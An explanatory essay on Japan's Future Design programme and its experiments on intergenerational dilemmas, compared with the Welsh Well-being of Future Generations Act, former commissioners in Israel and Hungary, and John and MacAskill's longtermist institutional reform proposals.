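# Future Design at Kochi University of Technology and longtermist proposals for representing future generations

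## How Future Design works and what its experiments found

People not yet born cannot vote, buy anything or negotiate, although today's decisions about public debt, energy and water pipes will shape their lives. Future Design is a Japanese research programme and practice in which participants represent them by imagining that they live in a future year, often 2050 or 2060, at their present age. They argue or plan from that perspective. Such a group is called an imaginary future generation, and each member is called an imaginary future person. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo began the programme in 2012, and much of the early research came from Kochi University of Technology in western Japan.

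The programme responds to political short-termism, the tendency of political institutions to prefer near-term benefits to larger long-term ones. In *Future design*, a review of the first decade of studies, Saijo (2025) imagines a mayoral candidate who promises to immediately ban fossil-fuel vehicles, power plants and chemical fertilisers for the sake of future generations, and who would probably lose. In his account, markets also fail to serve future generations, because future people have no money to spend in them.

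Longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority, starts from a similar worry. Saijo, who takes the term from the philosopher William MacAskill, says longtermism is a claim about what people ought to care about, while his own work focuses on the psychological capacity to care about it. He calls that capacity futurability. People exercise it when they find happiness in working for the happiness of later generations, even if they have to give up something now. His example is parents who eat less in a food shortage so that their children can eat. Future Design tries to get people to act the same way towards generations not yet born.

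### From Massachusetts to Kochi and Kyoto

Saijo describes the origin of Future Design in the Future Design Research Center's *Future Design Declaration*. In March 2012 he gave a seminar at the University of Massachusetts on a mechanism for solving social dilemmas, situations in which self-interest leaves the group worse off. At dinner someone pointed out that the mechanism left out future people. He proposed on the spot that an imaginary future generation could negotiate with the present one. A listener named Laura then told him that the Iroquois already did something similar, imagining themselves seven generations ahead before an important decision and thinking about the present from there. *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) traces the main idea to the Iroquois Confederacy's Great Law of Peace, but in Saijo's account he had the idea just before he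 heard about the Iroquois practice.

He was at Osaka University at the time and joined Kochi University of Technology in the spring of 2013. Yoshinori Nakagawa, who was already on the Kochi staff and helped develop the method, gives this date in his manual for practitioners, *Praxis of Future Design* (2024). The university's Research Institute for Future Design brought economists and psychologists together with biologists, engineers and neuroscientists. They worked on theory, ran experiments and surveys, and then took the method to municipalities. The institute's *Toward Designing Sustainable Societies* gives their shared premise that markets and democracy both serve people alive now.

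By early 2024 Saijo's papers listed him at Kyoto University of Advanced Science. *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), a working paper he co-wrote, still lists him there. The Kochi institute remains active. Koji Kotani, who co-authored the field experiments in Bangladesh and Nepal, gives it as his affiliation in *Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs* (Ghinna and Kotani, 2025).

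### A session, step by step

A full workshop has three stages, which Nakagawa recommends running in a fixed order. In the first, Present Design, participants discuss the theme as themselves. They might describe what Kochi Prefecture will look like in 2050 and the first steps they would take now. This stage mainly gives them something to compare with later, and organisers who are short of time drop it.

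The next step is Past Design, in which participants address people of the past, describing the present as the result of those people's decisions and sending them a message. At a workshop on the future of Mount Fuji in February 2024, about 40 people, including mountain-hut owners, guides and local officials, read two newspaper articles from 1964. One reported the opening of a toll road to the mountain's fifth station, and the other, published four months later, reported unprecedented numbers of climbers. Because participants are themselves a future generation to the people of 1964, they can practise that role using the present they know before the harder task of imagining themselves in the future.

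The organisers then begin the core of the method by telling participants that they have travelled to, say, 2054 at their current age and will go on living there. Participants describe the world around them and how it came to be, and send a message to the people of 2024. If time allows, they also write a "future history" of what happened between the arrival of that message and the world they have just described. Helpers correct participants' tenses as they go. If someone says the prefecture "will" limit the number of climbers, a helper replies that it did so thirty years ago. Nakagawa expects first-timers to struggle for about 20 minutes. The shortest version he describes takes half an hour, with five minutes in role. One of the longest consisted of six workshops over about six months in Kochi in 2021.

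According to the manual, small changes of wording can shift the discussion a good deal. If the instruction asks participants to describe "how you are living" in 2050, they may picture a bad future as well as a good one. Asking how they are "leading a happy life" may produce futures in which technology has solved everything, from which people today learn very little. Nakagawa's compromise is "striving to find happiness", and he suggests that organisers in Kochi add a major earthquake in 2035. A committee that knows what output it wants can write the topic into the instruction. What participants say as people of 2050 therefore depends partly on what the organisers chose to ask. Saijo concedes that facilitators can also steer a discussion without meaning to, and some practitioners keep facilitation to a minimum for that reason.

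### Changing what people want

Economists in mechanism design write rules that lead self-interested people to a socially good result. They treat people's preferences as fixed. A carbon tax, for example, can cut emissions without changing anyone's preferences. Saijo wants procedures that change preferences so that concern for future generations becomes ordinary.

Nakagawa offers a more specific account of how role-taking could do this. Present-day people cling to the status quo partly because change takes money and effort, and partly because they have already invested so much in existing arrangements. Someone speaking from 2054 does not bear these burdens and can look past them. This may free people from a bias, but present-day people will still bear the burdens, so a plan drawn up by participants who have stopped feeling them may be a worse plan.

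What people say in role cannot settle whether their preferences have changed, because someone whose values have shifted and someone dutifully playing a part will often say the same things. The choices they make after leaving the role are better evidence.

### The dilemma game

Most of the experimental work uses the intergenerational sustainability dilemma game. Three people form a "generation" and have ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. *Futurability, Survivability, and the Non‐Steady State in the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma* (Saijo, 2024) uses a dollar version in which option A pays the first group $36 and option B pays $27. If the group chooses A, both options pay $9 less for the groups that follow, so the next group chooses between $27 and $18. If it chooses B, the next group has the same choice between $36 and $27. The original experiment had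 the same structure in yen, with 3,600 for A, 2,700 for B and a reduction of 900.

A group that picks A earns $9 more but costs every later group $9. The gain and loss cancel out if only one group follows, and the total falls if more do. Over four generations, a chain that always picks A earns 36 + 27 + 18 + 9 = $90, while one that always picks B earns 4 × 27 = $108. Over three generations, both earn $81. The fifth group in the always-A chain must choose between earning nothing and losing $9. Later groups cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so reciprocity cannot explain why a group picks B.

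Saijo has also worked the dilemma out on paper with survival at stake. Each generation *i* holds resources *y*, invests *f* and consumes the rest, and the next generation inherits

*y*ᵢ₊₁ = *y*ᵢ + (*f*ᵢ − 9).

The first generation starts with 36 units, and nobody can survive on fewer than 15. If no generation invests, consumption runs 36, 27, 18 and then humanity dies out. In another case, the first generation consumes everything, but the second notices the danger, lives on 15 of its 27 units and invests the other 12. The third inherits 30, also lives on 15 and invests 15, which brings the fourth back to 36. Saijo uses this case to argue that intergenerational equity looks different when a society has to change course, because some generation has to accept less than its predecessors had. The model does not determine how much less a generation can fairly be asked to accept. A rule based only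 on total happiness would require the first generation to invest the maximum of 21, because every later generation could then consume 39 forever.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) reports the first experiment at Kochi, run in February and June 2014. Of the 210 students recruited, 180 made decisions, in 60 groups of three. The groups formed twelve chains of five deciding generations. In seven chains, one member of each group drew a card assigning them the role of imaginary future person, with instructions to negotiate for later groups. That member's pay still depended on the present group's choice. B was the choice of 28% of groups without an imaginary future person (7 of 25) and 60% of groups with one (21 of 35). These are percentages of groups, although the working paper's abstract uses the word "participants".

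The difference is large and remained after controls for a group's place in the chain and the size of its stakes. Ordinary groups were more likely to choose B when they had more "prosocial" members (people whose questionnaire answers show that they value others' payoffs and equality). In groups with an imaginary future person, the number of prosocial members made no significant difference, perhaps because the role supplied the concern for others that some members lacked.

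Still, the evidence is weaker than 60 groups suggests, because each group could read the earlier decisions in its chain on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent. The experimenters kept the word "generation" out of the instructions, but they explicitly told the card-holder to put later groups' benefits first. Students who heard this from a researcher at their own university could guess what was expected of them. The sacrifice was also small, since choosing B cost a group $9, or about $3 per person, in a session that paid around $20 on average.

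Timilsina and colleagues reviewed recordings of the discussions. Some groups had a "neutral icebreaker", someone who opened the discussion unprompted and without taking a side. Groups with an icebreaker, an imaginary future person or both discussed a wider range of ideas and treated later generations better. The icebreakers were not randomly assigned, so the groups that had one may have differed in other ways. But the finding raises the possibility that part of the effect comes from better conversation, whether an icebreaker or an imaginary future person starts it.

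In Dhaka, Bangladesh, about 30% of groups chose B with or without an imaginary future person, according to Saijo's review. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo then introduced the "future ahead and back" mechanism in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential solution* (2017). All three group members first play the next generation and say what they would want the current one to choose. They then return to their own position and choose again. The group adopts the answer if both rounds agree and votes if they differ. With this mechanism, the share of groups choosing B rose to over 80%.

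This result bears more directly on Saijo's claim about preferences, since participants made the final choice as themselves. In the revised paper, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution* (2023), Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo report that the procedure shifted even groups of "proself" people, who put their own payoff first, toward B. A less ambitious possible explanation is that participants wanted to be consistent. Anyone who had just asked an earlier group for B would have to contradict themselves openly to take A a few minutes later, and most people dislike that.

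The third test took place in four Nepalese cities. Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues (2019), in *Accountability as a resolution for intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, recruited people from occupations such as banking, health and transport and formed 154 groups. The plain game was played by 59 groups, 47 had an imaginary future person, and 48 used an accountability mechanism. Each group using this mechanism wrote down its reasons and its advice for later groups, and the researchers passed these notes down the chain. B was chosen by 64% of the plain groups and 85% of the accountable ones, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.014). When asked which concept was closest to their reasons, groups most often chose the largest total benefit across all generations.

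| Place | Plain game | With an imaginary future person | With another procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochi (students) | 28% | 60% | not tried |
| Dhaka | about 30% | about 30% | over 80%, everyone plays the next generation first |
| Four cities in Nepal | 64% | 70% | 85%, accountability mechanism |

In the middle column, the rise from 64% to 70% in Nepal was not statistically significant, so the device Future Design began with has a clear effect in only one of these three places. High baseline generosity in Nepal may have left less room for it to work. The abstract of the journal version, *Does Being Intergenerationally Accountable Resolve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?* (Timilsina, Kotani and colleagues, 2023), mentions only the plain and accountable groups, and Saijo's summary of the study gives the 64% and the 85% but not the 70%. The stakes in Nepal were also lower than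 in Kochi, with average pay of about $3.

Accountability has the practical advantage that a government can adopt it without asking anyone to imagine anything. Saijo notes that Japan's 1999 law on access to administrative information does not require officials to publish how they reached a decision unless someone asks.

Saijo reports that laboratory studies have failed to show that two other ideas work. The first is Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, which gives some voters extra votes to cast for the young or unborn. The second is the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device of choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society. The Demeny voting result fits Saijo's view that extra votes achieve little if voters still want the same things, but it is weak support, since an experiment can fail to find an effect for many reasons.

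### Yahaba

In the Kochi game, a single advocate for future generations bargains with two people who have no such role. In the town workshops, Saijo explains, whole groups imagine taking a time machine to the future, looking around and sending back advice, and nobody is told to represent the future. The jump from 28% to 60% in the game is therefore weak evidence about whether the workshops work, and the case for them rests mostly on what happened in Yahaba, a commuter town outside Morioka in northern Japan.

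In 2015 Japan's Cabinet Office asked local governments for a vision of 2060, and Yahaba spent six months developing one with two types of residents' groups. The first type looked ahead from the present and mostly projected current problems forward. For example, they wanted to avoid a shortage of nursing homes. Residents in the second type wore the *happi* coats used at the town's festivals and spoke as inhabitants of 2060. Their best-known proposal was to turn Mount Nansho, a local peak, into a nature park named after the writer Kenji Miyazawa, who is said to have climbed it before he wrote *Night on the Galactic Railroad*.

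In *What do people say when they become “future people”?*, Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues (2020) report that the present-day groups put economic development and the wealth gap first, while the imaginary future generations gave more weight to slow-moving problems such as the global environment. Saijo reports that negotiations between the two kinds of group often ended in deadlock, and later sessions usually had each participant play both parts.

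Ritsuji Yoshioka next ran sessions on the town's water supply with the same citizens. They proposed a higher water rate, and the town raised it. This is the most persuasive result from Yahaba, because the people who proposed the increase would have to pay it. But no comparison group discussed the water supply without the role-play, and Yahaba was already training many of its staff as facilitators before Future Design began there. Good ordinary deliberation might therefore have led to the same proposal.

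The mayor, Shozo Takahashi, declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" in 2018 and set up a Future Strategy Office, which later became a full department. In May of that year, 30 people met to discuss the town's next comprehensive plan: 22 residents, four town officials and four people from the Ministry of Finance. They all talked for an hour as themselves, then for an hour as residents of 2048. Hiromitsu and colleagues found that when participants spoke as future residents, they turned towards basic needs that every generation shares. Because the future role always came second, some of the change may reflect the extra hour of discussion. The researchers also concluded that the setting of the discussion strongly affects how well people take on the role, which makes it harder to predict what would happen in another town.

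The participants were volunteers, and nobody had elected them to speak for Yahaba's residents, present or future. The town did not adopt their visions as its own. Instead, there was a vote on specific proposals that fitted the town's strategic goals. Saijo accepts that this raises a problem of legitimacy. He adds that random selection, the usual source of legitimacy for a citizens' assembly, cannot fully solve it because people who do not yet exist cannot be included in the draw.

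Little is known about whether the experience changes people for long. Saijo calls for longer-term studies and warns that success in Japanese towns may not carry over to places with other traditions of government. The evidence is largely anecdotal. After workshops in the city of Uji in the 2018 fiscal year, some of the keenest participants formed a citizens' group, and Nakagawa learned in 2024 that it was still active. Saijo describes officials in Yahaba who began to use their own judgement on behalf of residents instead of merely carrying out assigned tasks.

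Yahaba has at least continued the practice without the researchers. In 2017 an official in one town had whispered to Saijo that the researchers were only there to collect data and write papers. Saijo responded with a set of principles, one of which requires researchers to fade away. They withdrew from Yahaba in the 2023 fiscal year, once town staff found they could run the sessions alone. According to the Future Design Research Center, the town has since begun drafting a Future Design ordinance that would make every resident a commissioner for future generations, a role that Wales gives to one official.

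## Laws and commissioners for future generations compared with Future Design

Wales created a commissioner for future generations in the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. The Act binds about fifty public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, all 22 local councils, the health boards and the fire services. Each must "carry out sustainable development" by publishing objectives that contribute as much as possible to seven national goals and taking all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals are a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language.

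Section 5 of the 2015 Act requires officials to do this in a way that seeks to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". To do so, they must take account of five "ways of working": balancing the short term against the long term, preventing problems, checking how one objective affects others, collaborating with other bodies, and involving people who reflect the diversity of the population. These rules cover only how officials decide, so a council that has properly weighed the long term can still choose the short term.

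The Act also created a commissioner for future generations. Sophie Howe was the first to hold the post, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. The commissioner advises public bodies, reports before each election to the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), and can open a formal investigation, called a section 20 review. The commissioner has no veto, and a body under review must supply evidence and reply to the recommendations but need not follow them. According to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), Walker called the review "the strongest power that I have" but conceded that it was not a strong one. He described his job as that of a promoter, the weakest type of commissioner in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by contrast, can enforce legal standards.

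### The M4 relief road

The best-known dispute under the Act was over the Welsh Government's plan to build 23 km of motorway south of Newport, across the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. In *Summary Proof of Evidence*, Howe (2017) told the public inquiry that the road was not in future generations' interests, that ministers had not adequately followed the five ways of working, and that £1 billion could do more good elsewhere. BBC News reported in *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner* that she also accused ministers of misinterpreting their own law. Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism* that the government called her criticism "wholly unwarranted" in its closing submission.

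After 83 days of hearings, the inspector sided with the government. According to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019), he found that there was a "compelling case" for the road, that it was probably good value for money, and that no alternative route was better. He also expected the government's replacement habitat to leave the Levels larger and in better ecological condition in the medium term.

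The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused the road anyway on 4 June 2019. Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport*, gave two reasons. The cabinet had decided five weeks earlier not to fund the project, so he could not justify forcing people to sell their land for it. He would also have refused the road even if the government could afford it, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the harm to the Levels. He considered the government's well-being objectives, among other documents, but discusses the Act itself only near the end of the letter, in a list of other legal duties. He concludes there that refusing the road would not breach the Act, without saying that building it would have.

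Howe welcomed the decision and credited the government with considering the needs of current and future generations (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). Her intervention may have had effects that a decision letter would not record. For two years, opponents of the road could point to a public official who shared their view, and an argument like hers could plausibly have affected how much weight Drakeford gave to environmental harm. But nobody can separate her influence from the effects of other changes. Wales had a new First Minister, the government had just declared a climate emergency, and the estimated cost had passed £1.5 billion, after an earlier First Minister had said in 2015 that it would be "nowhere near" £1 billion.

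The refusal also did not settle what the Act means. Supporters and opponents of the motorway had both claimed that the Act supported their position. Later that month, Howe arranged a meeting with the government about their "fundamental differences" in interpreting it (Clark, 2019, *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*).

### Ten years of results

Parents had already tried to use the Act in court to stop Neath Port Talbot council from closing Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. Mrs Justice Lambert dismissed their case in March 2019. In *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*, BBC News quotes her describing the Act's duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". She ruled that judicial review, the procedure for challenging public decisions in court, was not the way to enforce it. She also found that the closure was not inconsistent with the council's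 own well-being objectives. This finding suggests a weakness in the Act's design, because each public body writes the objectives that others judge it against.

The ruling may not settle the question, because it came at an early stage of the case and Howe said that it would not set a precedent. The legal scholar Caer Smyth told the Senedd committee that courts could probably enforce some parts of the Act, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working, because they already enforce similar duties in environmental law. Such a claim, if successful, could show that a council had ignored the long term, but it would not oblige the council to reach a different decision. Several witnesses told the committee that nobody had yet successfully used the Act to challenge a public body.

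The official evaluations are mixed. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General for Wales, reported in 2025 that the Act was influencing long-term planning and day-to-day decisions, but that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. He concluded that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", and said that the health system in particular had some way to go. Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals. His *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) urged politicians to set out a vision for the next 50 years alongside their commitments for the next five, and made 50 recommendations, including a review of the Act.

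In March 2026 the committee reached much the same view as the auditor. Its chair, Jenny Rathbone, said in the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) that public bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes". Few of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part in the inquiry knew much about the Act. The Vale of Glamorgan council complained that local partnerships spend nearly half of each five-year cycle preparing an assessment and a plan. The economist Calvin Jones defended the commissioner's office by pointing out that it has only £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

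Several witnesses, Howe among them, said it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that all 13 Public Services Boards, which are local partnerships, are working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the 2025 report. This is better evidence than general praise for a change in culture, although some boards might have started anyway, and an assessment does not itself reduce the risks it identifies. Howe told the committee that the threat of a section 20 review had sometimes been enough to make bodies act, so a count of completed reviews may understate the power's effect.

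The committee recommended that the next Welsh Government review the Act by June 2027 and consider allowing the commissioner to bring legal challenges. After the May 2026 election, Walker asked the new government for an updated response to his recommendations by 1 November. He has also become more assertive. The committee had counted only two section 20 reviews, both by Howe. In November the office published a page on another, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) of "Project Ynni". The same month it published *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, though Walker has no power to impose a pause.

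### What happened in Israel and Hungary

Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible for the Act, told the committee that leaving citizens without enforceable rights had been an "intentional policy choice". Two older offices had stronger powers than the Welsh one, but both later lost them.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under Shlomo Shoham, a former judge. He could demand information from public bodies and delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion on it. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor and later abolished the post. The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop cited the case to the Senedd committee as a warning that a commissioner with too much power may not last.

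Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as its first commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints and take part in court cases over environmental damage. The Fidesz party then won a two-thirds majority and passed a new constitution, which merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into a single office from 2012. The commissioner's post became a deputy's position in that office, with much less independence and authority, even though the same constitution obliges the state to preserve natural resources for future generations.

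The Israeli case fits the theory that strong powers provoke a backlash. The Hungarian case is weaker evidence for it, because the government reorganised all the ombudsmen at once and may not have objected to this one in particular. A parliamentary majority could remove or demote either office.

That is true of Wales too, and the Welsh office's ability to survive a hostile government is still untested. Labour passed the Act and led every Welsh Government for the next decade. A government could also weaken the office without repealing the Act, because ministers set its budget. Section 20 reviews cost extra, and a change in accounting rules has already stopped Walker from saving up for them. The committee called this "unacceptable" and proposed that the Senedd should eventually appoint and fund the commissioner itself. This would protect the office from ministers, but a parliament can also close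 such an office, as Israel's did with its own commission.

### Do the two approaches align?

Saijo writes that Future Design "aligns with" the Welsh Act, which he describes as creating a commissioner to represent unborn citizens in today's decisions. The two share an aim but differ on what present generations owe future ones. In the same paper, Saijo criticises the standard definition of sustainable development, which is almost word for word the principle in section 5 of the Act. He asks whether present needs must always be met, including those of affluent people whose way of life is causing the damage. Futurability may require people alive now to make sacrifices, whereas Welsh law directs officials to meet present and future needs alike.

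The approaches also differ in who speaks for the future. In Wales a paid official argues on future people's behalf, in her own name, and has to defend her advice in public. In Future Design, residents or officials speak as the future people themselves. The commissioner has no more of a mandate from unborn people than the volunteers in Yahaba had. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) also uses a future person's voice. Its foreword is narrated by Ameerah, a ten-year-old in the Wales of 2050, who thanks today's adults for clean air and for taking difficult decisions. But Ameerah is the office's own character, and her gratitude supports its message, whereas members of an imaginary future generation in Future Design have to work out for themselves what they would be grateful for, and may surprise the organisers.

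The Act's great advantage is that even a Welsh council with no interest in the long term must publish objectives and explain itself to an auditor. Future Design usually has no statutory force, so a town whose mayor dislikes the idea never holds a session. The evidence from Japanese towns therefore comes largely from places that wanted the method to work, whereas the Welsh evaluations include bodies that had no interest in the Act's aims. This may make the Welsh results look worse than they are.

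Future Design has a more direct method than laws and commissioners for changing what decision-makers want. An office alone does not change how officials deliberate, and a body can comply with the Act through paperwork kept separate from its real planning. One witness told the Senedd committee that some still do this. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which bodies adopt the Act's language while undermining its purpose. Future Design would have the same problem if role-play left participants' values unchanged. Still, supporters of the Welsh Act also want to change attitudes. Howe and Jane Davidson, the former minister who first championed the law, both told the committee that they preferred encouraging a change of culture to tougher enforcement. Saijo's claim of alignment is strongest on this point. Wales tries to change attitudes through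 years of advice and reporting, and Future Design through workshops that take an afternoon, but neither has good evidence that the change lasts.

A law is harder to drop than a workshop. Repealing the Welsh Act would take a vote and public debate, while a new mayor in Yahaba could let Future Design lapse without either, at least until the town passes its planned ordinance. Japan's Ministry of Finance set up a Future Design group in 2023, but a ministry can easily disband a working group.

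Both approaches struggle to measure success, and neither can wait for future generations to judge the results. The dilemma game gives Future Design a clear measure, but only of choices made in the game. Wales has national indicators of real conditions, but public bodies do not have to use them to track their own progress. Walker told the committee that the lack of a common framework made it "impossible" to assess progress towards the bodies' objectives.

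The differences suggest that each approach could supply what the other lacks. The Act requires public bodies to think long term and involve the public, but it doesn't specify how to run those discussions. A council could hold a Future Design session when drawing up its well-being objectives, which it would then have to publish and report on. This would also bring Wales closer to the accountability mechanism that worked in Nepal, especially if councils recorded their reasons for later generations to read as well as for today's auditors.

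### Cardiff and the United Nations

The commissioner's office has held at least one Future Design workshop, in Cardiff in late 2024, at its Future Generations Leadership Academy, a programme for young leaders. Saijo mentions the event in a March 2025 article for the United Nations University but gives no results. Masters and Ramakrishnan write in *The Promise of Future Design* that Ichihara and Ishii, two researchers from Kyoto's Research Institute for Humanity and Nature, tried the method in Cardiff, and that the trial demonstrated its "potential to advance intergenerational fairness". Without a comparison group, a trial can show only that people in Wales are willing to take part.

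The choice of participants is a little awkward for Saijo, who argues in the same article that older people are often better at the role. He reports that young participants imagining 2050 tend to describe flying cars and gadgets, perhaps because they expect to be alive then and are thinking about their own lives. Older participants more often redesign society. He bases this on observations from workshops and experiments but gives no figures.

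In September 2024, governments at the UN agreed on a Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Declaration commits states to take the interests of people not yet born into account. Saijo objects that the Pact's chapter on youth and future generations is mostly about the young. Governments also "took note" of the Secretary-General's proposal for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, and Saijo proposed that the envoy use Future Design. Participants of all ages in international meetings would speak as imaginary future persons, and the envoy would help them write future histories of how the world achieved peace or sustainable development.

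The UN has not appointed an envoy, so no envoy has taken up the idea. Saijo wrote in March 2025 that the appointment was under way. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the budget committee of member states declined to fund the post that June. The UN finished the job description by July 2025 but put the appointment "temporarily on hold", citing its finances and ongoing reforms. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, found the post still unfilled in August 2026.

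She sees more promise in less visible work, such as a planned network of staff across UN agencies who would promote long-term thinking. A Future Design session needs little more than a room and a facilitator, so members of that network could try one before the General Assembly reviews the Declaration in 2028, without waiting for an envoy. They would have no more power than Walker has to make governments act on the results.

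## Longtermist proposals and the longtermist view of Future Design

The Welsh commissioner argues for future people inside a political system that still rewards short-term choices. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill want to change what that system rewards. In their 2021 chapter *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, they argue that future people matter as much as people alive now and will probably outnumber them by thousands or millions to one. Governments spend over $25 trillion a year and could do a great deal for future people, but elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead.

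### Why governments look only a few years ahead

John and MacAskill divide the causes of political short-termism into epistemic, motivational and institutional causes. The epistemic causes concern what decision-makers know. Giving less weight to a benefit forty years away is rational if nobody can be sure it will arrive. But politicians also react more strongly to vivid events than to slow trends, and they copy whatever worked recently. In the chapter's example, governments may have assumed that the new coronavirus would behave like SARS and MERS when they could have made forecasts from its own infection and death rates.

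Motivational causes affect even well-informed people. Many are impatient, and most favour themselves, their families and their communities, who are all alive now. The institutional causes include elections, which reward policies with visible benefits and hidden costs, and budget rules that count only the next few years. Governments also cannot bind their successors, so voters have good reason to distrust a promise to spend today's taxes on something due in 2060.

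Future Design works almost entirely by changing participants' motivation. Role-play may make 2060 more vivid, but it gives participants no new information about that year and leaves elections and budget rules as they were. The dilemma game removes the other causes of short-termism altogether, since every group knows exactly what option A will cost the next one and no participant is running for office. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the method would work in a ministry that cannot predict a policy's effects, or for a mayor facing re-election. The accountability mechanism from Nepal is a partial exception, because it passes information forward and gives each group a reason to think about how later ones will judge it.

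### Four reforms

John and MacAskill first propose research institutions and archivists inside government to track long-term trends, summarise research for legislators and report on the likely effects of policies. Publishing these reports would also change incentives, since voters and rival parties could use them against a government that ignored a known problem. Their main precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for the US Congress between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed the office despite this record. John and MacAskill would let the new institutions set their own agenda and have professional associations choose the researchers, but neither safeguard would stop a legislature from cutting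 their funding.

A posterity impact assessment is a mandatory statement of a proposed law's effects on future generations, modelled on the environmental assessments that many countries require. It would apply to any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. In the "soft" version, the penalty for a harmful bill would be embarrassment. In the "hard" version, legislators would have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage, and expected benefits could offset the premium. John and MacAskill want the assessments to have no cut-off date and not to discount harms merely because they come late. They do not explain how an insurer would price damage expected in 300 years. Under their precedent, a bill Lord Bird introduced in the House of Lords, public bodies would look at least 25 years ahead.

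The futures assembly is a permanent citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, that advises the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a national legislator's, set their own agenda and call in experts. Choosing them by lot removes the incentives to win elections and please donors. The government could reject their advice, but John and MacAskill expect this to damage its reputation, since the advice would have nearly the authority of a public consensus. They point to Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose deliberations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. However, living voters cared intensely about abortion and could punish politicians who ignored the issue, and advice on behalf of people in 2300 would lack the support of such voters.

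The boldest proposal is an upper house of parliament that serves only future generations. Every law would need the consent of both houses. Most of the upper house's members would be chosen by lottery from voters, and some by lottery from experts. The house would set measurable long-term targets together with an independent research body. Each member's pension would depend on results several decades later, so members would have to be young enough to collect it. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and say it is decades or centuries away, partly because of what happened to the commissioners in Israel and Hungary. They also concede that it needs a culture more concerned with the long term than any modern country has. Future Design tries to build such a culture, so it could be useful groundwork even for reformers who find role-play odd.

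### Role-players and assembly members

| | Imaginary future generation | Futures assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Usually volunteers or officials | 50 to 250 citizens chosen by lot |
| Task | Speak as people living in a future year | Advise on behalf of all future generations |
| Time served | Half an hour to about six months of workshops | About two years, full time |
| Reward | None that depends on later results | A high salary, plus a later bonus in one version |
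| Horizon | Often 2050 or 2060 | Centuries or more |

Choosing participants by lottery protects against self-selection. People who volunteer for a workshop about 2060 may already care about that future, in which case the workshop will look more successful than it would with a cross-section of the town. Saijo does not insist on a lottery and sees an advantage in doing without one, since leaders who already hold power could then take part. He proposes that the heads of the G7 governments spend some of their meetings speaking as the leaders of 2050, which none of them has tried. They would have some legitimacy, although it would come from voters in the 2020s.

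The two bodies also rely on different motives. John and MacAskill expect much of the motivation to come from an explicit mandate. John's later chapter, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, offers limited evidence for this. When asked to vote on their children's behalf, a sizable minority of parents chose a different party from their usual one. He credits this finding to the Kochi institute, but the study he cites is a 2012 discussion paper in Hitotsubashi University's repository, from before Saijo moved to Kochi. The finding seems to conflict with the laboratory tests in which Demeny voting failed, but both could be right, because a parent can switch parties without accepting any sacrifice.

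John doubts that a mandate is enough, because public pressure, impatience, weakness of will and corruption could all undermine it. He therefore proposes bonuses as well. Each assembly would decide the bonus of the assembly that sat 30 years earlier. Its own bonus would be decided 30 years later, based partly on how fairly it had judged the earlier assembly. The assembly of 2030 would want to please the assembly of 2060, which would want to please the assembly of 2090, and so on.

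The economist Charlotte Siegmann works out in an appendix when self-interested members would keep to this scheme. The condition is

*γ* < 1 − *δ*.

Here *γ* is the pleasure a member gets from giving away one unit of bonus, compared with receiving it. *δ* is the share of a promised bonus's value lost over the 30-year wait through impatience, the risk of death and the risk that a government abolishes the assembly. A member will refuse to hand out an undeserved bonus only if handing it out would put at least *γ*/(1 − *δ*) times that amount of their own bonus at risk.

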